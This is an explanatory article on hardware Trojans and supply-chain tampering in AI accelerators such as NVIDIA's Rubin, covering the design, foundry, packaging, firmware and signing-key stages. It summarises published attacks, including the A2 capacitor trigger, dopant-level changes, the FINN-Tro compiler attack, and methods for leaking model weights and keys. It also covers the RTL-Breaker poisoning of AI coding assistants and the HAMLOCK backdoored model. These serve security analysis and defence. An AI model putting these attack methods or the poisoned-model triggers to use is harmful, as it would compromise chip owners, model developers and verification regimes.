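# Hardware backdoors and tampering in AI accelerator chips

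## What is a hardware backdoor, and how is an AI chip made?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centers or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A hardware backdoor is a hidden function that someone deliberately placed in such a chip, its package, its circuit board or its firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, an article on defending chip designs, argues that compromised hardware can undermine any defense made of software alone, because all software runs on hardware.

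Buyers of accelerators mostly have to trust the maker about what is inside them. This matters to AI developers, who load onto these chips their model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND warns that a thief who has the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. It also matters to governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists security features inside AI chips as one way for governments to check each other's compliance, and counts untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with this method.

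### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

Hardware backdoors include hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit, and malicious firmware on an unaltered circuit. Most of the research literature concerns Trojans.

A typical Trojan has two parts: the trigger is the condition that activates it, and the payload is what it does once active. Until the trigger occurs, the chip behaves like a clean one. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* sorts digital triggers by what sets them off: a particular input value, the passage of time, or a series of inputs in the right order. Its example of a time trigger is a 40-bit counter, which needs 2<sup>40</sup> steps to run down, or a little over 18 minutes in a chip that takes a billion steps a second. A typical test of a design before manufacture might cover 10 million steps, or a hundredth of a second of the chip's operation, and would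 end long before the Trojan activated. A value trigger can be even harder to find. If the trigger is one particular 128-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all.

The same article divides payloads into emitters, which send out extra information, and corrupters, which alter data the chip was already handling. Emitters are easier for the attacker because altering data tends to break something else and draw attention.

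Some Trojans have no trigger. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* dismisses these "always on" backdoors as too obvious to get past a validation team. That reasoning works for a chip that gives wrong answers, but less well for the kind of Trojan that *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) describes, where the payload doesn't change the chip's logical outputs and acts through something like temperature or current.

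A backdoor and an accidental flaw may do the same damage to a chip's owner. They differ in intent, which is hard to determine from the circuit. *Design for Assurance* (2023), a paper on finding Trojans in bought-in designs, says there is "no strict line" between a Trojan and a design flaw that tests have trouble reaching. An attacker can therefore pass a backdoor off as a mistake, and *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024), from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, gives this as one reason why so few confirmed cases are public.

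In physical tampering, someone with the finished chip in hand probes it, alters it or reads secrets out of it. Tampering affects one unit at a time, whereas a change to the design affects every unit made from it. Tampering can also create a backdoor, for example when someone solders an extra component onto a board in transit. A Trojan can also make tampering easier by weakening the chip's defenses against it.

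### One accelerator, from design code to data center

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU is a good example because it is current and the company names many of its suppliers. NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that systems built around Rubin had begun shipping in volume. NVIDIA owns no chip factories. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a supply chain concentrated mainly in Asia and a "fabless" strategy, in which outside suppliers handle every phase of manufacturing.

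A chip starts as a specification, which engineers turn into design code. This code, written in a language such as Verilog, describes how data moves between the chip's storage cells and what the logic does to it. NVIDIA had about 31,000 people in research and development at the end of its 2026 fiscal year. Only some of them work on any one chip, but *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* estimates that thousands of engineers, often spread across several organizations and continents, may have access to a piece of hardware during its creation.

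Modern chips contain tens or hundreds of design blocks bought from outside suppliers, many of them small teams. These blocks are called IP cores. *ZTEE*, an essay on supply chains for secure chips by the blockchain research group Flashbots, lists memory controllers and clock circuits as typical purchases, and Cadence, Synopsys, Rambus and SiFive as typical sellers. A buyer may receive a block as readable code or as a finished layout.

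Design software then converts the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the wires between them, and converts the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing of every layer of the chip. Synopsys and Cadence are the largest suppliers of this software. The layout also depends on a kit of standard building blocks from the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip, so the foundry contributes to the design before it receives any files. Validation engineers test the design during this work, often in teams much larger than the design team, but they mainly look for bugs. The company could then do a security review of the complete design, but according to *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, complexity and deadlines prevent this in practice, and the company sends the design off without one.

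The foundry or a specialist mask shop uses the layout to make the masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer's pattern. The foundry prints the layers on top of each other on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that holds many copies of the chip. TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry for Rubin.

Manufacturers then cut the wafer into separate chips, or dies, and package them. A Rubin GPU has two dies, each as large as the printing equipment can expose at once, according to WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU*. TSMC's packaging technology, CoWoS, joins them to each other and to 288 gigabytes of memory. Park Ji-eun (2026) reports for the Korean outlet iNews24 that the memory comes as eight stacks of chips. Each stack has its own manufacturer and history. NVIDIA buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics supply substrates, the small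 boards on which packaged dies sit, and Amkor and SPIL also do packaging.

At some point during these steps, the chip also gets a secret key. The key belongs to the root of trust, the small part of the chip that its other security checks depend on. The chip can use the key to produce an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. Some manufacturers generate the key outside the chip and then write it in. Flashbots rejects this practice because whoever generated the key can keep a copy. An attacker with a copy can impersonate a genuine chip, and no examination of the circuit would reveal the problem.

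Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet carry out assembly and further testing. A finished Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, and NVIDIA now ships more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs. Flashbots says up to ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. A February 2026 US license for sales of NVIDIA's older H200 to certain Chinese customers also requires the chips to be inspected in the United States first.

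The last party in the chain is the operator, usually a cloud company, which houses the hardware for years. Each time the machine starts, the root of trust is supposed to check the firmware before it runs. Updates keep changing the firmware long after the chip has left the factory.

### Process nodes

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named in nanometers. A smaller number means a newer process that packs transistors, the switches that make up a chip's logic, more tightly. The number once corresponded to a dimension on the chip but is now closer to a product name. Flashbots puts the most advanced processes at around 2 nanometers. Rubin uses N3P, a version of TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Many simpler chips still use 65-, 90- or 130-nanometer processes.

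Leading-edge AI chips have far more transistors than older chips. Rubin has 336 billion, about 62 percent more than the preceding Blackwell GB300, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Intel's Core 2 Duo, a mainstream computer processor of 2006 made at 65 nanometers, had 291 million. Rubin therefore has more than a thousand times as many, and each of its two dies has nearly 600 times as many. Many older-node chips, such as simple controllers, are far smaller than the Core 2 Duo. The number of metal wiring layers has grown much less, from eight in Intel's 65-nanometer process to around fifteen or more in leading-edge processes. An inspector who strips a modern chip layer by layer therefore has perhaps twice as many layers to remove, but hundreds of times as many transistors to examine, all of them smaller.

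Flashbots notes that as chip features shrink, probing a chip for its secrets becomes much harder, but finding Trojans also becomes harder because imaging equipment has limited precision.

### Whom to distrust

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who might attack and what they can reach. For chips, the main choice is whom to distrust, and a defense that works under one choice may be useless under another.

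A threat at the design stage can come from several sources. *Hardware Trojans in Power Conversion Circuits* (2023) distinguishes the supplier of a bought-in block, who controls only that block, from an attacker inside the design house, who can reach the whole chip. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) adds outside contractors and compromised design software. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* includes the validation engineers, who check everyone else's work for errors. It treats disgruntled employees and people planted by spy agencies as a greater risk than sabotage by the company itself, which it considers unlikely because a company that wants to stay in business has no reason to sell damaged products. That reasoning is sensible for an ordinary commercial sale, but it is less reassuring if the company's government can give it orders.

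An untrusted foundry starts with a clean layout. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) assumes the foundry can add, replace or remove circuitry in that layout. Checks on the design code cannot catch these changes because the foundry makes them later. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) therefore excludes foundry Trojans and says that only tests on finished silicon can find them.

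Backdoors inserted by the designer get less attention. They are part of the layout, so every chip made from it contains them. Showing that a finished chip matches its layout perfectly rules out tampering by the foundry, but not by the designer. Comparing chips with each other also misses the backdoor, because they all have it. Many detection methods rely on a reference chip known to be clean, called a "golden chip" in the literature, and such a chip exists only if someone trustworthy has vouched for the design.

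Packaging companies, board assemblers and whoever installs the keys form another group. They matter more for accelerators than for simple chips because an accelerator combines many separately made parts. The last party is the operator, the company that has the machine in its building. A cloud customer may completely trust the chip's maker but not the operator.

International agreements on AI would raise these fears together. The Prover is the party showing that it keeps a rule, and the Verifier is the party checking. If the Prover runs the chips, the Verifier has to worry that the Prover has altered them to give false reports. The Prover may also suspect that chips from the Verifier's country leak the Prover's models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of chips that attest to their own location. Anyone who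 extracts such a chip's private key can fake its reported location. They assume that the cheaters will be well-resourced states.

### How capable is the attacker?

Much of the argument about chip complexity depends on whether an "unsophisticated" attacker could plant a backdoor, so the word needs a fixed meaning. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* ranks operations on a scale of five operational-capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), based on their people, time, money and starting access.

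| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack tools, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
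| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Each category includes the abilities of those below it, and RAND describes the boundaries as thresholds on a continuum. An unsophisticated attacker is one in OC1 or OC2. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for facilities meant to protect models against the most advanced states.

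RAND drew up the scale for the theft of model weights by any route, from guessed passwords to armed break-ins, so it fits chip backdoors only roughly. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence for the lower categories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, they asked experts to rate different attacks for each category. The experts judged software supply chain attacks feasible even for OC1, but hardware supply chain attacks substantially harder for OC1 and OC2, because these take physical access, manufacturing relationships or a sustained presence that most amateurs lack. The judgments cover hardware in general and do not distinguish a leading-edge accelerator from a cheap controller on the same board.

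Access can also make up for a small budget. An engineer at a supplier of design blocks might spend almost nothing and still reach code that will end up in millions of chips. RAND puts such a person in OC3 on its scale, the same category as criminal groups with a million dollars to spend.

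## Where could a backdoor be put in?

Insiders are a threat at every step of a chip's production. Intel's white paper *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (Areno, 2020) matched known attacks to seven stages in a component's life, and the malicious insider was the only entry under all seven. An insider's options, and the number of chips they can affect, vary greatly between stages.

### Design code and bought-in blocks

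Polian, Becker and Regazzoni warn in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that attackers can target even a chip's specification, before anyone writes code. Areno gives the example of a supplier who proposes a harmless-looking change that lets an attacker push the chip into an undefined state. Engineers who then build and test the chip exactly as specified would reproduce the weakness.

Matthew Hicks, a hardware security researcher at Virginia Tech, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that a Trojan is a lot easier to insert in a chip's design code than at the foundry. He says designing a chip is very similar to writing software.

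The Illinois Malicious Processor was an early demonstration of how little code a hardware backdoor takes. King, Tucek and colleagues made two malicious versions of Leon3, an open-source processor design with about 1.79 million logic gates (*Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, 2008).

The first version adds 959 gates, which took 68 extra lines of design code. The added circuit checks passing data for a secret sequence of bytes. After a match, the processor stops enforcing the barrier between ordinary programs and the operating system's memory. The team used this to give an ordinary program full administrator rights. The attacker must first get a program running on the machine, but that program needs no special permissions.

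The second version has 1,341 extra gates and 117 extra lines. It adds a hidden mode in which the processor runs the attacker's code from a reserved part of its internal memory that other software cannot see. To load the code, the attacker sends the machine an unrequested network packet. The operating system inspects the packet before discarding it, and that inspection brings the code into the processor. With this code loaded, anyone can log in to any account with the password "letmein". The same circuit can also run code that steals passwords, which the team tested in simulation. The attacker can therefore choose the code years after the chip was made, and change it later.

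The added gates increased the size of the processor by 0.05 and 0.08 percent. At roughly four transistors per gate, 1,341 gates would contain about one 60-millionth of the transistors in a Rubin GPU. The team tested its processors in working hardware, but on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the user can rewire after manufacture, rather than on a custom-made chip. Stealing a password file through the backdoor slowed the machine by 1.34 percent, compared with 1.32 percent for a thief who had the real password. Leaving the hidden mode on permanently slowed it by 13 percent, which an attentive operator might notice.

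Reading the code offers the best chance of catching such a change. Leon3 has about 11,000 lines, and a determined reviewer could read them all. An accelerator with tens or hundreds of bought-in blocks is much harder to review, particularly as some blocks arrive as finished layouts with no code to read.

A supplier can put a backdoor in a block it sells without any access to the chip company, because the company installs the block itself. The harm a malicious block can do depends on what it connects to. A memory controller could copy or alter any data on its way to memory. A clock circuit handles no data, but could stop the chip or make it unreliable. A popular block goes into chips from many companies, so its supplier may be able to compromise more chips than an insider at any one of those companies. Jason Oberg of the security company Cycuity told Semiconductor Engineering that buyers get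 little information about the security of these blocks.

Buyers could scan the combined design with automatic detectors, but these have trouble with designs of realistic size. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) planted Trojan-like patterns in designs with up to millions of connections, and representative state-of-the-art machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The patterns were harmless and left the chip's functions unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show whether a working Trojan would also get past a design project's other checks.

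### Design tools

A compromised design tool can add a backdoor even if every engineer is honest. *Circuit CAD Tools as a Security Threat* (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2008) reported that tampering with the tools, or just with the scripts that run them, can easily compromise a chip. *CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019) examined the main classes of tool, from those that generate the circuit to those that verify and test it, and concluded that all of them are possible routes for an attack, to different degrees. It demonstrated attacks on several designs, including the ARM Cortex-M0, a small commercial processor. Compromised verification tools are especially worrying because they could let through a Trojan that another tool had added.

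The attacker could be an employee of the tool company or someone who breaks into its systems. An attacker could also tamper with plug-ins for the design tools. Areno notes that many third-party plug-ins are unsigned, so a customer has no good way to tell whether someone altered them in transit.

In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) carried out an attack of this kind on AI accelerators. They modified FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained neural network into an accelerator design for an FPGA. The modified compiler leaves the user's trained model unchanged but adds a Trojan to the accelerator's last layer, which computes a score for each possible answer. The Trojan counts the inputs that the accelerator processes. In one mode it alters the scores on every fifth input, and in the other it alters them on every input from the fifth onward.

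FINN can check an accelerator by comparing its answer with the original model's, but it tests only one input before resetting the design. The Trojan's counter therefore never reached five, and the test missed the Trojan. On a real FPGA board, the most severe version cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 93 to 10 percent, no better than random guessing. Speed hardly changed, and the design used at most 6.7 percent more of the FPGA's basic logic units on one network and 2.5 percent more on the other.

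With these settings, a user who tried a few dozen labeled images on the finished board would notice the problem. An attacker could set the counter far higher, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, and the accelerator would work properly until long after such a test. They attacked a small network on a hobbyist-sized board. Commercial tools for designing data-center chips have more checks, but a test that always starts from a fresh state would have the same weakness in any of them.

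A backdoor could also be put in the library of standard cells, the ready-made gates that layout software places by the million. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026) hid Trojans inside the cells and tested the method on open-source benchmark designs. A netlist normally lists each cell by its type, so an engineer examining it would find an ordinary gate in the expected place. The team recommends that chip companies check the contents of cells as well as the connections between them.

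AI coding assistants have created a new way to insert a backdoor, possibly without access to any company in the supply chain. In *RTL-Breaker*, an attack described in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), the attacker plants examples in the public code that developers use to train these assistants. The poisoned assistant behaves normally until a prompt contains a rare keyword, such as "secure" or "robust". It then writes a circuit with a Trojan, or a poorer circuit than the engineer asked for, such as a slow adder in place of a fast one. The code is valid and can pass standard functional checks. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) notes that such a flaw cannot be reversed once a foundry manufactures the chip.

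This seems to be the design-stage attack most open to an amateur, since anyone can publish code. It is also the least reliable, because the attacker needs the poisoned code to end up in the training data, an engineer to use the keyword on a part of the chip that matters, and the reviewers to miss the result.

### The foundry

A foundry receives a finished layout and must return working chips. An attacker at the foundry cannot make the chip larger or move its existing parts. The layout also lacks the names engineers gave to parts of the circuit, so the attacker has to work out which of millions or billions of cells is worth attacking. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) questioned whether a foundry could realistically add the kind of Trojan that researchers had been putting into design code, because finding room for the gates and connecting them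 could be impractical, and an inspector with a microscope could easily see them. Later work has mostly tried to make the change to the chip smaller.

#### Adding a cell: A2

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) reduced the trigger to a single added cell. Cells typically fill only 60 to 70 percent of a chip's area because the wiring needs space, which leaves gaps where an attacker could add cells.

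A conventional trigger that counts events needs a lot of logic; a digital version of A2 took 91 cells. A2 replaces the counter with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The capacitor draws its charge from a wire that ordinary software rarely switches between 0 and 1. Each switch adds a little charge, which slowly leaks away, so the voltage stays near zero in normal use. If a program switches the wire rapidly, charge arrives faster than it can leak, and the voltage rises. Once the voltage passes a threshold, the circuit forces one chosen bit in the processor to a new value. Communications of the ACM's *Are Computer Chips the New Security Threat?* compares the process to filling a bucket with a hole in it, which works only if the water is poured quickly.

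The backdoor changes the bit that records whether the current program has operating-system privileges, so a program written to charge the capacitor can take over the machine. Design checks miss the trigger because they treat every wire as either 0 or 1, and a partly charged capacitor is neither. The charge also leaks away within about one to five microseconds of the last switch, so a long test is less likely to set off the backdoor than it would be with a digital counter, which may keep its count.

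Unlike most Trojan researchers, Yang and colleagues had their chip manufactured. They used a 65-nanometer process and the open-source OR1200 processor, and built two versions of the attack, one with a single capacitor and one in which two capacitors have to fill. Both worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Rapid switching filled the capacitor after around 7 to 14 switches on average, depending on the circuit and the speed. Five ordinary benchmark programs, run at the same six temperatures, never set off either version.

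The attack's physical traces were tiny. Its circuitry took up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area. In simulation, the trigger used at most half a microwatt, while the whole processor drew between 6,000 and 24,000 microwatts depending on the program. The trigger delayed the wire it was attached to by about 1.2 picoseconds, compared with a clock cycle of about 4,000 picoseconds.

This is strong evidence that A2 works and that anyone is unlikely to trigger it by accident. The evidence that inspectors would miss it is weaker, because the team inferred this from the size, power and delay figures. The team also had an advantage over a real attacker at a foundry, because it had laid out the processor itself and knew which wire was which. The attacker would have to reconstruct the circuit from the layout and then find the privilege bit by simulation. Yang and colleagues think this is feasible,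 and note that chip companies already have tools for reconstructing the circuit.

#### Swapping cells

An attacker who replaces existing cells doesn't need free space. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) searched for pairs of cells that look the same under an electron microscope but give opposite outputs. They then swapped such cells in the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Three swaps in a 65-nanometer version, or two in a 28-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. The replacement cells connected to the same points as the originals, so the attack needed no new wiring.

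A foundry employee with access to the files could make the swaps alone, and so could an outsider who tampered with the files on their way to the foundry. The normal production process would then build the change into the chips.

Dorschel and colleagues worked with complete layouts and existing microscope images, and did not manufacture the altered chips. Their Trojan also has no trigger, so a test program that succeeded in doing something forbidden would expose it at once. They say a version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

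#### Changing the dopants

In 2013, Becker and colleagues designed a Trojan that changes only the dopants, the impurities that manufacturers put into silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Dopants come in two types, and swapping the types in parts of a transistor can leave the logic gate it belongs to stuck at 1 or 0. The Trojan adds no cells, and the metal wiring and the outlines of the transistors look exactly as they should.

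Becker and colleagues applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to make encryption keys, which are easier to guess when they are less random. The generator computes each 128-bit output from two secret 128-bit values, which it keeps updating. The Trojan fixes all of one value and all but *n* bits of the other, so an attacker who knows the fixed bits has only 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible outputs to try. With *n* = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can search. A clean chip has more than 10<sup>38</sup> possible outputs. Fixing that many bits means altering four transistors in each of 224 storage cells, or about 900 transistors in total.

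The altered generator's last step is a strong encryption function, so its output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the fixed bits. With *n* = 32, it passed the standard statistical tests from NIST, the US standards agency. The chip also runs a self-test each time it starts, in which it runs the generator on a known input and compares a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. The attacker can get around this by searching in advance for fixed bits that give the right checksum, which takes about 2 billion tries on average. The self-test still catches ordinary manufacturing faults, so it raises no suspicion.

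This always-on Trojan shows that a backdoor without a trigger can still be hard to notice if its only effect is to make a secret easier to guess. Yang and colleagues point out that the method can only alter existing circuits, which makes complicated triggers difficult. The 2013 work also used only layout and simulation. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) examined a real chip that used the same principle and found that the dopant types do show up under an electron microscope or an ion beam, contrary to what Becker and colleagues had assumed.

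#### Attacks aimed at AI accelerators

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes how a foundry or block supplier could make an accelerator's multiply-accumulate units wear out early. These units do most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The chip passes the designer's tests when new but starts to make errors later. Becker and colleagues had judged earlier aging attacks to be of limited use, because it is hard to predict when a given chip will fail. This unpredictability matters less to an attacker who only wants a competitor's chips to become unreliable. *HAMLOCK* (2025) pairs a tampered AI model with a hardware Trojan, which an attacker could add at the foundry or during design. The Trojan only has to compare a few bits, so it can be very small.

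A change to the masks goes into every chip printed from them, and only an examination of finished chips can reveal it. A chip's owner cannot remove the change and can at best avoid using the affected part, for example by getting random numbers from somewhere else. A foundry's owners have a strong reason not to tamper with chips. Milos Prvulovic of Georgia Tech told Communications of the ACM that a semiconductor company caught doing it would most likely go out of business.

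### Packaging, testing and key loading

A packaging company receives finished dies, which it cannot easily rewire, but it could swap one for a malicious copy or add an extra one. Areno describes counterfeit components that look and work like the real part but have an additional function. An electrical test might expose them through unusual power use or speed, but they are easy to slip in where parts are only inspected visually. An attacker who cannot get into the packaging plant could target one of its suppliers, so that the plant receives good and bad parts mixed together.

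Replacing the main die of an accelerator this way would be extremely difficult, because the attacker would need a working copy of a leading-edge GPU and a foundry to make it. The smaller parts around it are more plausible targets. For example, the memory stacks in a Rubin package come from outside suppliers, and every number the GPU stores in a stack passes through that stack's circuitry.

The problem will grow if companies begin to buy chiplets, small dies meant to be combined in one package, on an open market. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the chiplets' origins will be harder to trace. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus told the magazine that a package of chiplets from different vendors will largely be only as secure as its least secure chiplet. These are warnings and not demonstrated attacks.

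Chips are tested and loaded with keys at around the same time, and an attacker at this stage can create a backdoor without changing the circuit. According to Areno, a dishonest tester could falsify results to hide a Trojan that someone else had added. Whoever loads the keys could give the chips weak ones. An attacker could also target the chip's settings. Chips usually start in an open manufacturing mode that gives testers full access, and the manufacturer later locks them, often by permanently blowing tiny fuses. Oberg warns that an attacker who can turn the open mode back on has a backdoor. These attacks affect the chips that the dishonest person handles, which could be a few or a whole production run. The designer could catch some of these attacks by having a different company retest a sample.

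### Circuit boards and delivery

An attacker can also add a component to the accelerator's circuit board without altering the accelerator itself. Takshashila's survey describes small devices that connect to the board's wiring or to a chip's pins, where they can alter functions or install malware. The attacker might work at the board factory, in a warehouse or for a delivery company. Areno notes that alterations in transit happen after the most extensive tests and range from fairly simple to extremely complex.

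A component on the board can only interfere with signals that reach the board. In an accelerator like Rubin, traffic between the GPU and its main memory stays inside the package, so it would be hard for a board implant to read model weights from that traffic. It could more easily interfere with the memory chip that stores the firmware, the controller that lets operators manage the machine remotely, or the links to other machines.

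Adding a malicious part to a circuit board affects one machine, one shipment or at most one factory's output, so it suits an attacker with a particular victim in mind. Anyone with photographs of a clean board has a reasonable chance of spotting the part, unless it is hidden inside or under a legitimate one. The owner can then replace the board. Removing only the added part may not be enough, because it could already have changed the firmware.

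### Firmware and signing keys

Firmware attacks require no change to the hardware. Areno wrote in 2020 that devices often store firmware in memory with no protection against changes and run it without checking it. Anyone who can write to that memory, from a factory worker to an intruder in the data center, could install a malicious version.

Chips with a root of trust check the firmware before they run it. The manufacturer signs each version with a private key, and the chip verifies the signature with the matching public key. This stops attackers unless they have the private key. An attacker who has it can sign firmware that contains a backdoor, and the chip will accept it because the check doesn't examine what the firmware does.

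An attacker could get malicious firmware signed by stealing the signing key, bribing an employee who is allowed to use it, or breaking into the system that prepares new versions for signing. A government could also order the manufacturer to sign malicious firmware. If the chip accepts earlier versions, an attacker may instead be able to install an old one that has a valid signature and a known flaw.

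A signing key can give an attacker wider reach than any other method here, because it works on chips that are already in use. The attacker still has to deliver the firmware, either through the manufacturer's normal updates or through access to particular machines. One malicious update from the manufacturer could reach every chip that accepts the key. An attacker with access to particular machines could instead target a single data center, and other customers would have no chance to notice because their chips would be clean.

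Attestation helps in some of these cases. The chip's signed statement can include a digital fingerprint of its firmware, which a Verifier could check against a list of approved fingerprints. The check won't catch a malicious version that the manufacturer itself has approved, because that version's fingerprint will be on the list.

Malicious firmware is the easiest backdoor for both the owner and the attacker to remove. The owner can install a clean version, provided the malicious one does not block or fake the update. The attacker can do the same before an inspection, and an inspector who later took the chip apart would find nothing wrong. A stolen signing key can be a longer-lasting problem, because a chip that has the public key permanently built in and no way to switch to another will keep accepting any firmware the thief signs.

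### The stages compared

| Stage | Access the attacker needs | Chips affected | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design code | A job on the design team, or a way into its network | Every chip made from the design | No, though software can sometimes avoid the affected part |
| Bought-in block | A job at the supplier, or a way into its systems | Every chip that contains the block, often from several companies | No, as for design code |
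| Design tools and cell libraries | Control of the tool, a plug-in, a script or the library; for AI assistants, possibly only their training data | Potentially every design made with them | No for a manufactured chip; an FPGA can be reprogrammed |
| Foundry | The layout files or masks, and enough knowledge of the circuit to find a target | Every chip printed from the altered masks | No |
| Packaging | Physical access to the dies, or control of a parts supplier | The units or batches that contain the altered part | Only by replacing the whole package |
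| Testing and key loading | Access to the test equipment, keys or chip settings | The units that pass through that station | Sometimes, if the chip accepts new keys or settings |
| Board and delivery | Physical access to the board | One machine, a shipment or a factory's output | Usually, by replacing the board and checking the firmware |
| Signed firmware | The signing key or control of the signing process, and a way to deliver the update | From one machine to every chip that accepts the key | Usually, with clean firmware; a stolen key may remain usable |

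## What could a backdoored AI chip do?

A backdoored AI chip could leak secrets, corrupt results or shut down on command. It could also misreport its own activity, which would undermine any agreement that relied on those reports. The owner would notice a shutdown immediately, but a leak could go on for years without affecting the chip's work.

### Leaking secrets

An accelerator handles model weights, the text that users send, and the cryptographic keys that protect both. The chip has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, so a Trojan in the right place could read them, though getting them out of the data center is harder.

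A backdoor could send stolen data openly over the network, but the operator might notice a large transfer. A stealthier backdoor would use a hidden channel, such as tiny changes in the timing of ordinary traffic or in the chip's power use. These channels tend to be slow, because larger or more frequent changes are easier to notice.

Suppose such a channel carries 1 kilobit (1,000 bits) per second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it would take 8 billion seconds, or about 254 years. A 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a second.

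| Secret | Size | Time at 1 kilobit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | 256 bits | 0.26 seconds | 0.0003 seconds |
| Page of text | 3,000 bytes | 24 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Source code for a small program | 100,000 bytes | 13 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 254 years | 93 days |

A slow hidden channel therefore threatens keys far more than weights. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the model could still use a stolen key to decrypt the weights. A key from the root of trust would let a thief fake the chip's attestations.

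A deliberate backdoor could target cryptographic keys during the short time they spend in GPU memory. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, a team there used an accidental flaw to show that an attacker who shares a machine with a victim can steal keys from that memory.

The 254-year figure assumes a single channel. Slow channels protect weights much less if the attacker can coordinate a whole data center. If 1,000 backdoored chips each sent a different part of the model at 1 kilobit per second, they would finish in about three months, and 100,000 chips would need less than a day. Large models are already divided between chips. A one-terabyte model, for example, needs at least four Rubin GPUs, which hold 288 gigabytes each. The attacker would still have to make each chip send the right part and collect all the pieces, and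 the operator would have many more chances to notice.

A backdoored chip can leak data without a hidden channel. If its random number generator is weakened, like the one Becker and colleagues designed, an attacker who intercepts encrypted traffic can guess the key.

NVIDIA's accelerators have a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to stop even the data center's staff from reading a customer's data. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the feature should keep weights and keys from anyone with privileged access to the infrastructure, but excludes physical attacks and side channels (unintended signals such as timing and power use). The feature also relies on the GPU to enforce it, so it offers little protection against a backdoor in the GPU.

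### Corrupting chosen results

A Trojan needs very little circuitry to make an accelerator give wrong answers at random, as Ahmed and colleagues' counter did. Making the chip give a particular wrong answer to a particular kind of input is much harder, because the chip only processes numbers, and a circuit that could recognize a face or a road sign in them would be large enough to attract attention.

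*HAMLOCK* avoids this problem by using the AI model itself to recognize a pattern chosen by the attacker. The attacker changes at most three of the model's neurons, the units that each compute one number, so that they produce unusually high values when an image contains the pattern. In the experiments, the pattern was a three-by-three-pixel square. The altered model still classifies these images correctly, so its owner sees nothing wrong.

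The rest of the backdoor is in the chip. One small circuit checks a few bits of the chosen neurons' output. When the values are high enough, it activates another circuit, which raises the score of the answer the attacker wants. The model then gives that answer, whatever the image shows.

The team, from the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida, tested the attack on three image-recognition networks (LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18) and four standard image collections, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs in 1,000 categories. The attack succeeded on every image that contained the pattern with one altered neuron, and on 93 to 100 percent of them with three. Without the malicious circuits, the altered models gave the attacker's answer at most 0.6 percent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than three percentage points.

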